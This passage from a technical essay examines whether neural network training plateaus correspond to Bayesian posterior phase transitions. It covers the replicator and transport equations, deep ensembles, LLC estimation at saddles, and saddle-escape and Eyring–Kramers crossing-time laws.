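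In a six-layer linear network, SGD learned the five target strengths in decreasing order, as gradient descent did, but took longer. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the noise mainly affects the timing of the transitions and leaves their order unchanged. The separate equations for each direction depend on the assumptions about balance and alignment, but the order also held in experiments that met those assumptions only approximately. These experiments don't show what happens when inputs are correlated and the order depends on accumulated pulls, as in the three-feature example. In that case, a change in timing could also change which saddle comes next.

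The continuous model also does not predict the timing accurately. In one comparison, it learned all the directions in about 30 units of time, while SGD took about 200.

The noise doesn't turn the run into a sample from a posterior either. With noiseless targets, the learned strength settles exactly at s, whereas a posterior at finite n has some spread around s. With noisy targets, the learned strength approximately follows a Boltzmann (Gibbs) distribution, but only around the solution the run has already reached.

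### The same critical points

If no posterior is at work in training, the simplest explanation for the resemblance between the two sequences is that both depend on the same critical points. Pesme and Flammarion point out that a stage with little movement must lie close to a critical point, and the minimizers inside the posterior's phases are critical points too. Both processes therefore have the same possible stages, which the loss function determines. Chen and colleagues regard the shared critical points as a sign of a deeper link, but on this view those points may be the only link.

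This is plausible but incomplete. A diagonal network with ten features has 1,024 possible sets of active features, and a run that learns the features one by one visits only 11 of them. If a posterior visits the same 11, the fact that the same 1,024 sets are available to both doesn't explain why.

For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a larger target coefficient means a stronger signal. Training therefore learns that coefficient sooner, and the posterior needs fewer observations to favour it, as in the four-weight network.

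When features are correlated, training and the posterior use different information. Training adds up the gradients along its path, while the posterior compares the losses of finished fits. The two can still agree, but the three-feature example showed that they need not. The common-cause explanation therefore predicts agreement where the strongest signals are also the most useful additions to the fit, and disagreement where correlations or starting weights favor another feature early in training. Researchers could test this in diagonal networks, where they can calculate the training sequence exactly and sample the posterior.

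### The objection from special architectures

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the complete sequences come from networks nobody uses in practice. Most of these networks are linear in their inputs, and the proofs let the starting weights shrink to zero. No theorem lists the saddles for the transformers in which Hoogland and colleagues found stages.

The second part of the reply concerns complexity. Dynamical theories measure it in active coefficients, rank, neurons or attention heads, depending on the architecture. Zhang, Saxe and Latham define it as the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express the solution. This definition can't be used to compare a stage in an attention layer with one in a ReLU network, or to detect a change that leaves the number of units the same. The LLC is defined the same way for every model whose loss has a suitable local minimum,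 and researchers can estimate it without knowing what the units are.

The point about scope is correct, and it limits what anyone can infer about large networks. The point about complexity is weaker, because Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm lists the saddles and jump times without a measure of complexity. In the two-feature example, the number of active coefficients doesn't rise at every step. A general measure would help to compare stages across networks, but the LLC is undefined at the saddles where these runs spend most of their time.

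A dynamical theory of all networks would instead have to identify what, besides the current saddle, determines the next one. In linear networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the saddle and the data are enough, because the network learns the strongest remaining direction next. Predicting the next saddle in diagonal networks with correlated features also requires the accumulated pulls. Kumar and Haupt's results suggest that the direction of the small weights plays a similar role in deeper networks, but nobody has proved what information is sufficient there.

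## Whether a training plateau and a posterior phase are the same kind of thing

A training plateau belongs to a single point, often near a saddle, while a posterior phase belongs to a distribution and contains a minimum. The views described so far compare the two as though they could match, but a theorem linking them has to account for both differences.

### The single-particle objection

In statistical physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's equilibrium distribution as a condition such as temperature varies. The posterior fits this definition well. It is a Gibbs distribution with n as the inverse temperature, and its average loss drops when one phase replaces another, much as the energy of water drops when it freezes. A training run has a single position at each step rather than a distribution, so the definition does not apply to it. The researchers who proposed developmental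 interpretability conceded in 2023 that "there's no meaningful sense in physics of phase transitions of an individual particle".

They replied that the geometry of the loss landscape causes both kinds of transition. This is a weaker claim than their conjecture that most training transitions are genuine phase transitions, because two processes can depend on the same landscape and still respond to different features of it. One can see which features matter to each process by writing down how it moves probability around.

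### How the posterior moves mass

Take the idealized posterior p_n = φ exp(−nL)/Z_n, with the population loss in place of L_n, and let n vary continuously. Then log p_n = log φ − nL − log Z_n. The derivative of Z_n is −∫ L φ exp(−nL) dw, which equals −Z_n E[L], where E is the average under p_n. Differentiating log p_n therefore gives −L + E[L], or

∂p/∂n = −p (L − E[L]).

The density rises wherever the loss is below the current average and falls wherever it is above. This is the replicator equation from biology, which describes how natural selection changes the make-up of a population. Here, the fitness of a weight setting is −L. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) derives the equation for a posterior that incorporates data gradually. Parameters correspond to traits, the prior to the current population, and the likelihood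 to the fitness landscape. The equation has no term for mutation, so weights with zero prior density never gain mass.

Integrating over two regions A and B shows how they compete:

d/dn log(P(B)/P(A)) = E_A[L] − E_B[L],

where P is posterior mass and E_A is the posterior average within A. The distance between the regions doesn't appear, and neither does the height of any barrier between them. B gains on A at a rate that depends only on their average losses.

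Differentiating the free energy formula gives an average loss of about L(w*) + λ/n within a phase. In the earlier example of two phases α and β with ΔL = −0.01 and Δλ = 1, the more complex phase β has the higher average loss at small n, because most of its weights fit worse than its best ones. Its mass relative to α's therefore falls until n = 100, where it reaches 2.7%. The ratio then rises, and the two phases have equal mass at n ≈ 647.

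The average loss over the whole posterior changes at the rate

dE[L]/dn = −E[L(L − E[L])] = −Var(L).

This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the variance in fitness. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that this equality can fail when the fitness of a type depends on the sizes of the populations. It holds exactly here because the loss of a weight setting doesn't depend on how much mass other settings have.

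The posterior's average loss therefore levels off when nearly all of the posterior's mass has nearly the same loss. Within a single phase, the variance of the loss is about λ/n². When two phases share the mass, the difference between their losses adds to this variance. At n ≈ 647 in the example, it adds about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times the variance within the phases if their LLCs are 1 and 2.

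### How training moves mass

To compare training with this, start many independent runs at random and let ρ(w,t) be their density at time t. Each run follows gradient flow. For any smooth function f that vanishes far away, the chain rule gives the rate at which its average over the runs changes:

d/dt ∫ fρ dw = −∫ ρ ∇f·∇L dw = ∫ f ∇·(ρ∇L) dw.

The last step is integration by parts. Since this holds for every such f,

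∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L).

This is the Fokker–Planck equation without its noise term. The number of runs in a region changes only when runs cross its boundary, so mass has to travel through all the space between two phases. Setting f = L, with L in place of a function that vanishes far away and no runs escaping to infinity, gives the rate for the mean loss:

dE[L]/dt = −E[|∇L|²].

Training stalls where the gradient is close to zero, whereas the posterior stalls when its mass lies on parameters with nearly equal loss. Suppose two wells have the same shape but minimum losses of 0.01 and 0, and each starts with half the mass. Gradient flow leaves half the mass in each well forever. Posterior reweighting reduces the worse well's share to 1% by a sample size of n ≈ 460, however high the barrier between the wells is.

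For a single training run, ρ is a point mass. The transport equation moves that point along gradient flow, but the reweighting equation leaves it fixed for every n, because the loss has zero variance at a single point.

If the starting distribution is the same as the prior, the posterior at sample size n consists of the untrained networks, each weighted in proportion to exp(−nL). The trained ensemble consists of the same networks, equally weighted, after training has moved each one to lower loss.

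### One function, two geometries

Both equations describe steepest descent on the mean loss ∫ Lp dw of a distribution p. They differ in how they measure the size of a change in p, which determines the steepest direction.

In the Fisher–Rao geometry, a small change σ in the density p has squared size ∫ σ²/p dw. Adding a given amount of density is therefore a larger change where p is small, regardless of where the density came from. The direction of steepest descent is the σ that minimizes ∫ Lσ dw + ½∫ σ²/p dw while keeping the total mass at 1. The solution is σ = −p(L − E[L]), which is the posterior's equation. Pathiraja and Wacker prove a more general version in which fitness can also depend on the rest of the population.

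In the Wasserstein geometry, a change in a distribution p is given by a velocity v(w) for the mass at each point w, and its squared size is ∫ p|v|² dw. The distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance the mass can move to turn one into the other. Minimizing ∫ p v·∇L dw + ½∫ p|v|² dw gives v = −∇L, so every point follows gradient flow. The same equation follows from the general formula for Wasserstein gradient flows in *Variational Modelling* (2014).

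Even in a single well, no rescaling of time makes an ensemble trained by gradient flow match the posterior as the sample size n grows. Let L = ½(w − 1)², and let both the prior and the starting distribution be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior then has mean n/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1), while the ensemble at time t has mean 1 − e^(−t) and variance e^(−2t). The means agree if n + 1 = e^t, but the variances agree if n + 1 = e^(2t). The timing form of the missing theorem could still hold despite this mismatch, since it only requires the right phase at the right time.

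The same contrast applies to noisy training. Take the posterior for a fixed data set of size N as the target, and measure a distribution's distance from it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Steepest descent on this divergence in the Wasserstein geometry is Langevin dynamics. Crucinio and Pathiraja (2026), in *Properties and limitations of geometric tempering for gradient flow dynamics*, give the solution in the Fisher–Rao geometry, which is proportional to

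(starting density)^(e^(−t)) × (target density)^(1 − e^(−t)).

If the Fisher–Rao flow starts at the prior, its density at time t is proportional to φ exp(−N(1 − e^(−t))L), again with L in place of L_N. This is the posterior at sample size n = N(1 − e^(−t)), so the flow passes through the posterior for every smaller sample size on its way to the target. Langevin dynamics starts at the same density, descends the same function and has the same target, but generally takes a different path.

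Neither transport nor reweighting is always faster. In a one-dimensional test that starts from a standard Gaussian, Crucinio and Pathiraja find that transport is faster when the target is a narrow Gaussian around 20, where the starting distribution has almost no mass to reweight. When the target is a broad Gaussian around 1, reweighting eventually overtakes transport.

One can also combine the two geometries. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding the reweighting term to Langevin dynamics makes the eventual rate of convergence independent of the barriers between modes. The result requires the starting density to be close to the target and nowhere less than some fixed fraction of it. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes an implementation in which many particles follow Langevin dynamics, and at random times some disappear while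 others are duplicated. The book calls this a "teleportation" effect, and ordinary training has no such step.

In practice, a posterior is updated one whole observation at a time. Each new observation x subtracts its loss −log p(x|w) from the log density, up to normalization, and on average over x this is a step of size 1 along the Fisher–Rao flow. *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent* (2023) identifies such discrete steps with mirror descent, a standard optimization method. Bayesian updating is therefore related to the Fisher–Rao flow as SGD with a batch size of one is to gradient flow, except that each random example changes the probability density over weights instead of the weights themselves.

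### An ensemble of runs

The most direct answer to the single-particle objection is to study many runs instead of one. An ensemble of runs has a distribution, so one can ask what share of them is near each critical point at time t, just as one asks how much posterior mass is in each phase at sample size n.

This share can change sharply. For example, suppose the weights a and b in the two-weight network with s = 1 start as independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001. Only the component along a = b grows near the saddle, and its starting size affects the departure time only logarithmically. Half of the runs reach the half-way point between about t = 7.1 and t = 8.4, so most of the ensemble leaves the saddle within a period much shorter than the wait before it.

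A deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from random starting points and then combined, doesn't behave like a posterior. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) shows that in continuous time the ensemble follows the Wasserstein gradient flow of the mean loss. If the loss has countably many local minima and some technical conditions hold, the share of runs that ends at each minimum equals the probability of starting in its basin of attraction. Wild and colleagues conclude that this is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

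A minimum's basin of attraction differs from the low-loss volume that determines its LLC. For example, the earlier loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ has two minima, separated by a peak at −w₀/5. If the runs start evenly spread between −2w₀ and 2w₀, gradient flow takes 55% of them to w₀ and 45% to −w₀, and they stay there. For large n, the posterior puts nearly all its mass at w₀, which has the lower LLC. Moving the peak would change the share of runs that reach each minimum without affecting either LLC.

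The theorem assumes countably many minima, but neural networks usually have curves or surfaces of them. Wild and colleagues expect a similar result for such networks, and say that the final distribution still depends on the initial one.

Adding Langevin noise to every run makes the posterior the limiting distribution, but the runs may need a very long time to cross barriers, and the order of the limits then matters. Wild and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble of 20 runs on a loss that has 2,000 separate minima. The noise made the runs jitter around the bottom of their minima, but they ended in the same minima as they did without it, and 16 of the 20 were each the only run in their minimum.

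*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) instead makes the ensemble members repel each other. With a suitable repulsive force, the ensemble approximately follows the Wasserstein gradient flow towards the posterior. This is a new training method, though, and it still moves probability mass by transport. The distributions it passes through on the way to the posterior need not be posteriors themselves.

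The ensemble therefore only partly resolves the objection. It replaces the location of a single run with a probability distribution over locations, but that distribution doesn't follow the equation for a sequence of posteriors. The ensemble also can't explain why a particular run made a transition, since its members never interact.

### A posterior that follows the run

Another repair keeps the single run and surrounds it with a small posterior of its own. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this the local Bayesian model of a parameter w* on the training path. Its density is proportional to

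exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where β is an inverse temperature and γ is the strength of a Gaussian prior centred on w*. The prior acts like a spring that holds samples near the current weights.

Researchers can learn something about training from the local posterior. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16 × 16 grids in which occupied sites had to form a connected path from bottom to top. They used the local posterior to estimate how the network's loss responds to small changes in the density of occupied sites. The estimates suggested that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. When they retrained the network on data with more of these grids, it learned the rule faster.

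As a bridge to posterior transitions, however, the local posterior is circular. Suppose that its centre w_t follows gradient flow while n, β, γ and the data stay fixed. Differentiating its density as before gives

∂p/∂t = −γ p (w − E[w])·∇L(w_t).

The equation again describes reweighting, but the gradient at the run's current position drives that reweighting. The local posterior stops changing when the run reaches a plateau and changes again when the run leaves it. The two transitions coincide by construction, so their agreement can't be evidence that a Bayesian process causes the run to move.

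A posterior transition also requires two phases to compete for the same posterior mass, and the spring is meant to prevent this. Hoogland and colleagues' guide to the method lists a sampler escaping to a better optimum as a failure, and recommends making γ as small as possible without allowing such escapes. The full posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although no observed run did. A sampler that made this move would count as badly tuned.

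The local posterior is best understood as a way to measure the loss landscape around a training run. It doesn't make the run a sequence of Bayesian updates. Its measurements are hardest to interpret at saddles.

### Why a saddle has no free energy of its own

The free energy formula applies only to regions whose lowest point is in the interior. A small region around a saddle doesn't qualify, because some direction always leads downhill to its edge.

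The simplest case is L = L₀ + ½(x² − y²), restricted to the square where x and y lie between −r and r. With a constant prior, the restricted integral splits into two factors:

Z_n = e^(−nL₀) × ∫ e^(−nx²/2) dx × ∫ e^(ny²/2) dy.

The factor for x is the usual Gaussian one, about √(2π/n). The factor for y is largest at the edges and is about (2/(nr)) e^(nr²/2) for large n. Apart from the prior's constant, the free energy is therefore

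F_n ≈ n(L₀ − r²/2) + (3/2) log n + log r − log(2√(2π)).

Apart from the factor e^(−nL₀), which any region would have, the integral grows exponentially in n, at a rate that depends on r. At n = 1,000, doubling r from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the integral by about 1.4 million. Nearly all the mass in the larger square lies next to the two edges where the loss is lowest, and less than a millionth of it lies within 0.1 of the saddle in the downhill direction.

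An interior minimum in two dimensions has an LLC of at most 1, so the coefficient 3/2 can't be its LLC. The extra ½ comes from the border chosen around the saddle, where the loss has a slope instead of a flat bottom, so the coefficient describes that border.

Shrinking the square as n grows doesn't help. If r = c/√n, the exponential growth disappears and the free energy becomes nL₀ + log n plus a constant. A perfectly flat loss would give the same log n term, because the area of the square is 4c²/n. The coefficient of log n therefore depends only on the dimension of the space, not on the saddle.

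A saddle of the loss can hold much of the posterior mass when n is small and the prior still matters. In the two-weight network with its Gaussian prior, the negative log posterior is (n/2)(s − ab)² + (a² + b²)/(2σ²), up to a constant. Its curvature at the origin along a = b is 1/σ² − ns. While n is below 1/(sσ²), the prior outweighs the negative curvature of the loss, and the origin is a maximum of the posterior density. As n increases past that value, the maximum moves continuously away from the origin and satisfies ab = s − 1/(nσ²).

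In this case the saddle of L is the centre of a Bayesian phase, and the pair with the larger s leaves its saddle first. But no two separate minima compete, and there is no crossing like the one the free energy formula predicts. With σ = s = 1, the change comes at n = 1. To delay it until n = 1,000, the prior variance would have to be 0.001, so the prior has to get stronger as n grows. Watanabe's formula doesn't describe that regime because it keeps the prior fixed.

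### What the LLC estimator returns at a saddle

Researchers nevertheless estimate the LLC all along training runs. The estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

with the average taken over the local posterior around w*. At a minimum this is a sensible quantity. The more nearby weights fit almost as well as w*, the less the average loss rises above the loss at w*.

For a quadratic loss one can work out what the formula returns. In a direction with curvature h, the local posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction contributes

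½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

At a minimum of the loss, no curvature is negative, and a direction's contribution is close to the correct ½ if the spring is weak compared with nβh and close to zero if the spring is strong. In a downhill direction, h is negative and so is the contribution. If γ is also smaller than nβ|h|, the quadratic approximation breaks down because the spring can no longer hold the sampler. The table gives the contributions in terms of q = nβ|h|/γ.

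| q | Uphill direction | Downhill direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | −0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.237 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 0.455 | no finite value |

At a saddle with 17 uphill directions and one downhill direction, all equally curved, the estimate is 2.33 at q = 0.5 and −0.47 at q = 0.9. Only the strength of the spring differs between the two cases. A positive, stable estimate therefore doesn't show that the run is at a minimum.

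Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the weights during training are typically not at a local minimum, and that it is surprising for the method to work far from one. With strong enough localization, they still get stable estimates throughout training, and they call explaining this an open problem. They suggest that the estimator may return the LLC of some other potential, which has a critical point at the current weights. At a quadratic saddle, the loss plus the localization penalty is such a potential. If the penalty's strength γ is large enough, the sum has a minimum at w*, but its shape then depends partly on γ, which the researcher chooses. It is unknown whether this explains the estimates in transformers, whose loss landscapes are far from quadratic.

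A spring that is too strong can also hide the geometry of a true minimum. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated the coefficient in an eight-dimensional slice of weight space, where an ordinary quadratic minimum would give 4. The estimates were between about 0.00005 and 0.0003. The paper attributes these low values to the spring, which was much stronger than the curvature in the slice, and concludes that they can't distinguish an ordinary minimum from a degenerate one.

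### Negative estimates in the toy model

An LLC is positive by definition, or zero if the loss is completely flat around the point. A negative estimate means the sampler spent much of its time at a lower loss than it started from. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the starting point was not a minimum of the sampled loss, and notes that this can happen because training rarely reaches an exact minimum.

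The negative estimates in the toy model came from its highest-loss critical points. Chen and colleagues had used the same sampler settings at every critical point, since they couldn't know in advance which ones a run would visit. Traces of the loss showed some sampling chains dropping into a different phase, which is the kind of transition the sampler was supposed to help explain.

These points needn't be ordinary saddles. With four features and all four corners of the 4-gon switched off, the network outputs zero for every input, and it still does after small changes to the weights. The loss is therefore constant nearby, and the exact LLC is 0. But a chain that reaches the edge of this flat region can move to lower loss.

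To get usable values, Chen and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each group of critical points and ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point. They discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The remaining chains gave 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, close to the exact values of 7 and 8.5. They gave 9.9 for the 5+-gon, whose exact value is also 8.5.

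At the high-loss points, discarding the chains that went downhill changes what the estimator measures, because the remaining chains describe only the part of the neighbourhood where the loss is no lower. The step size at the highest-loss points was also a hundredth of that at the 6-gon, so noise alone would carry a chain only a tenth as far in the same number of steps. Some of the rise in the estimates from high-loss to low-loss points may therefore come from differences in how far the sampler could travel.

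The estimates may still rank the critical points correctly, and Chen and colleagues say the ranking agrees with the theory. A ranking is enough to show that complexity rose during a transition. The crossing equation, however, requires the actual LLCs, and these must describe how posterior mass scales with n. Most of the crossings calculated for the toy model's training transitions involve 4-gons, so they depend on estimates that may neither match the actual LLCs nor describe that scaling.

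### Measuring the function instead of the loss

One way to avoid the problem is to measure volume by how much a network's outputs change, rather than by the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs before and after a change in the weights. This divergence is never negative and is zero when the weights don't change, so every point on a training run, even a saddle of the loss, minimizes the divergence measured from that point.

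In the two-weight network, the output at the origin is zero and the divergence is ½(ab)². This is half of Levine's example a²b², so the exponent is ½ and the multiplicity is 2. On the curve of solutions, the divergence is ½(ab − s)², which gives an exponent of ½ and a multiplicity of 1. The saddle at the origin is more degenerate than the solution, as one would hope, but only in its multiplicity, since the exponent stays at ½ when the network learns.

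This coefficient is well defined at both ends of the transition, and it describes how many nearby weights compute almost the same function. But it can't replace λ in the free energy formula at the saddle, because the posterior depends on each network's loss on the data, and some networks that compute almost the same function as the saddle have a slightly lower loss. As n grows, the posterior puts more probability on those networks.

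## Whether escape times can be read from the free energy

The timing form of the missing theorem needs a rule, fixed before the run, that converts training time into sample size. The rule must reproduce how long each plateau lasts, or its escape time. For simple critical points, one can calculate the escape time and check whether it depends only on the loss L, the coefficient λ and the multiplicity m, which are the quantities in the free energy formula.

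### Leaving a saddle without noise

Take a saddle with one downhill direction of curvature μ < 0, and let y be the distance from the saddle in that direction. The loss is about L₀ − ½|μ|y², so gradient flow gives dy/dt = |μ|y. A run that starts at offset ε has y = εe^(|μ|t), and it reaches an exit radius r at

t = (1/|μ|) log(r/ε).

Halving ε adds only 0.69/|μ| to the escape time. In the two-weight network with s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, |μ| = 1 and ε ≈ 0.0014. The half-way point is at distance 1, so the formula gives t ≈ 6.6. The exact value is 6.9, because the weights' growth rate falls as their product approaches its target.

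This formula requires the saddle to be strict, which means that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. If the downhill direction is flatter, the loss might instead be L₀ − (κ/k)y^k with k ≥ 3 and κ > 0. Then dy/dt = κy^(k−1), and integrating from ε to r gives

t = (ε^(−(k−2)) − r^(−(k−2))) / (κ(k−2)).

The logarithm has become a power of 1/ε. For k = 3, halving the offset doubles the wait.

Multiplying more weights together produces such saddles. With three weights and the loss ½(s − abc)², if the weights start equal, gradient flow gives da/dt = a²(s − a³). While a is small, the right side is about sa², so escaping from a starting value of α takes t ≈ 1/(sα). For s = 1 and α = 0.001, that is about 1,000, compared with 6.9 for two weights.

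The Hessian at the origin of the three-weight network is zero, so the standard theorems about avoiding strict saddles don't cover it. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, prove that gradient flow still avoids many saddles of this kind. They take the lowest-order polynomial in the expansion of the loss around the saddle and restrict it to the unit sphere of directions. The theorem has two conditions:

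- Wherever the restricted polynomial is stationary and not negative, turning slightly in some direction must lower it to second order.
- The stationary directions must be isolated.

Under these conditions, the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to the saddle has measure zero. One of their examples is the three-weight loss with s = 1. For deep linear networks, they show that the origin meets the first condition if inputs and targets are correlated. They conjecture that the second condition is unnecessary.

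The theorem guarantees that almost every run eventually leaves, but it gives no upper bound on how long that takes. With s = 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the three-weight run leaves after about a million units of time, and training may stop long before then.

### An escape law for deep nonlinear networks

The same distinction between logarithmic and power-law waits holds in deep nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider fully connected networks with one output whose first k layers start at a small scale α, while the later layers start at ordinary size. They prove that the time to leave the saddle at the origin is, up to a constant factor,

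- 1/Γ for k = 1,
- log(1/α)/Γ for k = 2,
- α^(−(k−2))/Γ for k ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the product of the target y and the input x. Only the number of small layers affects the exponent, while adding layers of ordinary size changes the constant.

In a chain of single weights, the gradient for one small weight contains the product of the other k − 1 small weights, which gives dw/dt ∝ Γw^(k−1). A full network follows the same law only if its small layers grow together. Gradient flow guarantees this in linear networks because it keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant. With a smooth activation function σ, the difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh this expression is about −⅔z³, which is tiny while the signals z are small. Rawal and DeWeese show that the resulting imbalance stays negligible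 until the network has left the saddle.

The proof assumes gradient flow on the population squared loss and a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) > 0. Tanh and GELU meet the activation condition, but ReLU does not. The proof also requires that the network's initial output overlap with the target and that Γ be positive. If the target has no linear correlation with the input, the leading-order analysis gives no prediction.

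In experiments with k from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each k at the smallest α and used it to closely predict the escape times at the other scales. The law also worked for images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for ordinary gradient descent and SGD in place of gradient flow. When the target contained several features whose contributions partly cancelled, Γ predicted the times with an average error of 0.8%. Measures that didn't account for the cancellation were off by 38% or more.

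The law covers only the first escape. With a single output, all the target's features start to grow together along one direction, so the theorem doesn't describe a sequence of stages. Rawal and DeWeese do not settle what happens after the network leaves the saddle.

The free energy formula contains neither α nor k, so it reflects at most one of the three quantities in this law, Γ. When the data inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the best linear predictor lowers the loss by Γ²/2. The solution sets ab = s and abc = s both have λ = ½ and m = 1, but with s = 1 and α = 0.001 the second takes almost 150 times as long to reach.

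### Crossing a barrier with noise

At a local minimum there is no downhill direction, and gradient flow never leaves. With Langevin noise at temperature T, a run eventually crosses the barrier. Arrhenius' law describes the average time to leading order: it grows like e^(h/T), where h is the height of the lowest pass above the minimum. The Eyring–Kramers formula adds the factor in front. For a minimum x and a pass z, both with invertible Hessians H_x and H_z, the expected time is

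E[τ] ≈ (2π/|μ|) √(|det H_z| / det H_x) e^(h/T),

where μ is the single negative eigenvalue of H_z. Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein first proved it, according to *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015).

Their method expresses the time as a ratio. The numerator is the mass of the well, the integral of e^(−(L−L(x))/T) around x, which is about (2πT)^(d/2)/√det H_x in d dimensions. The denominator is the capacity of the pass, which measures how easily the process flows through it:

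(|μ|/2π) (2πT)^(d/2) e^(−h/T) / √|det H_z|.

Dividing one by the other gives the formula. The negative logarithm of the numerator is the well's free energy at n = 1/T, apart from the loss at the minimum and the prior.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, use this connection to bring λ and m into an escape time. If the well is degenerate, its mass is of order T^λ (log 1/T)^(m−1), as in Watanabe's formula. The expected time becomes

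E[τ] ≈ C T^(λ−d/2) (log 1/T)^(m−1) e^(h/T),

with a constant C that depends on the well's volume and the Hessian of the pass. The proof requires a real-analytic loss on a torus, a space that wraps around in every direction. The loss must be zero on exactly two connected sets, with a single lowest pass between them, and that pass must be a non-degenerate saddle with one downhill direction.

At low temperatures, a run therefore stays longer in a well with a lower λ. In two dimensions at T = 0.01, it stays about ten times as long in a well with λ = ½ as in one with λ = 1, ignoring constants. But raising the pass by only 0.05 multiplies the time by e⁵ ≈ 148.

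The two crossing times between a pair of wells share the same pass and the same capacity. Their ratio is therefore the ratio of the wells' masses:

(time from A to B) / (time from B to A) ≈ exp(F(B) − F(A)),

where F is the free energy at n = 1/T with a constant prior. Free energy fixes how the two times compare, but not either time itself.

A one-dimensional example shows how much freedom this leaves. Let

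L(w) = (1 − w²)² + b(1 − w²)⁴.

For every b ≥ 0 the minima are at w = ±1, with zero loss, curvature 8, λ = ½ and m = 1. The pass at w = 0 has height 1 + b and curvature −(4 + 8b). At T = 0.1, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives an expected crossing time of about 24,000 for b = 0 and 310 million for b = 1. In both cases the two wells have equal free energy, and its leading terms don't depend on b.

Degeneracy at the pass also changes the crossing time. If the loss falls away from the pass like the fourth power of the distance instead of the square, a width of order T^(1/4) replaces one of order T^(1/2) in the capacity. The crossing time then gains a factor T^(−1/4), which is 10 at T = 0.0001. If instead an uphill direction across the pass is quartic, the pass is wider and the time shrinks by the same power. *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula* (Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari,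 2022) estimates the capacity for a very general class of degenerate saddles that don't branch. Because λ and m describe the well, they don't capture these exponents at the pass.

The formula applies only in a limited way to neural network training. Wang and Zhu point out that extending it to SGD would require controlling noise that varies with the weights. Larsson notes that the standard theory of barrier crossing also doesn't cover drift along a connected set of minima.

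### The same free energy in different coordinates

A more general argument applies to every formula built from free energies. We can describe the same network with new weights v, where w = ψ(v) for some smooth, invertible function ψ. If the prior is transformed to match, each region keeps its posterior mass and hence its free energy. The LLC and the multiplicity also stay the same.

Gradient flow does change. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to v. By the chain rule, gradient descent on v moves the old weights according to

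dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w).

The extra factor JJᵀ changes the run's speed and usually its direction. In the simplest case, v = cw, J is 1/c times the identity, so the run follows the same path but takes c² times as long to reach each point. Wang and Zhu find the same factor for noisy runs, where stretching the parameter space by c at a fixed temperature multiplies the expected crossing time by c².

So two descriptions of one network can have identical free energies and different escape times, and no formula that uses only free energies can give the right times in both. A uniform factor of c² amounts to a change of learning rate, but one can also stretch some weights and not others. In the earlier network with two pairs of weights, doubling the scale of the first pair alone slows it to a quarter of its speed, which, as before, reverses the order even though the free energies are unchanged.

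Training uses one particular set of coordinates, the network's actual weights, so a formula for escape times could still exist. But it would need distances in those coordinates as well as the free energy.

Some relevant quantities do not change under any smooth change of coordinates, including the height of a barrier, the number of directions of negative curvature at a saddle, and whether the saddle is quadratic or flatter. A coordinate-free theory of training could include these quantities, but the free energies of the phases on either side do not contain them.

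### A counterexample for order

The following illustration compares learning orders without changing coordinates. One part of a network learns a target s₂ as a product of two weights, and a separate part learns a target s₃ as a product of three. The loss is

½(s₂ − ab)² + ½(s₃ − cde)²,

and all five weights start at α = 0.001. Let s₂ = 0.1 and s₃ = 0.2, so the three-factor target is twice as strong.

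The two-factor product reaches half its target at t ≈ 58, according to the logistic solution. The three-factor product takes until about t = 1/(s₃α) = 5,000, and exact integration gives 4,993. Training therefore learns the weaker signal, which the two-factor product fits, long before the stronger one.

For the posterior, we assume that each sample contains one observation of each product, with noise of variance 1, and that the observations average exactly to the targets. Every weight has a Gaussian prior with σ = 1. The two products are then independent, so we can integrate over each separately. The table gives the sample sizes at which the posterior probability that a product exceeds half its target reaches 50% and 90%. It also includes a stronger three-factor target for comparison.

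| Product | Half-way time in training | n for 50% | n for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, s = 0.1 | 58 | 45 | 870 |
| Three factors, s = 0.2 | 5,000 | 56 | 270 |
| Three factors, s = 0.4 | 2,500 | 19 | 75 |

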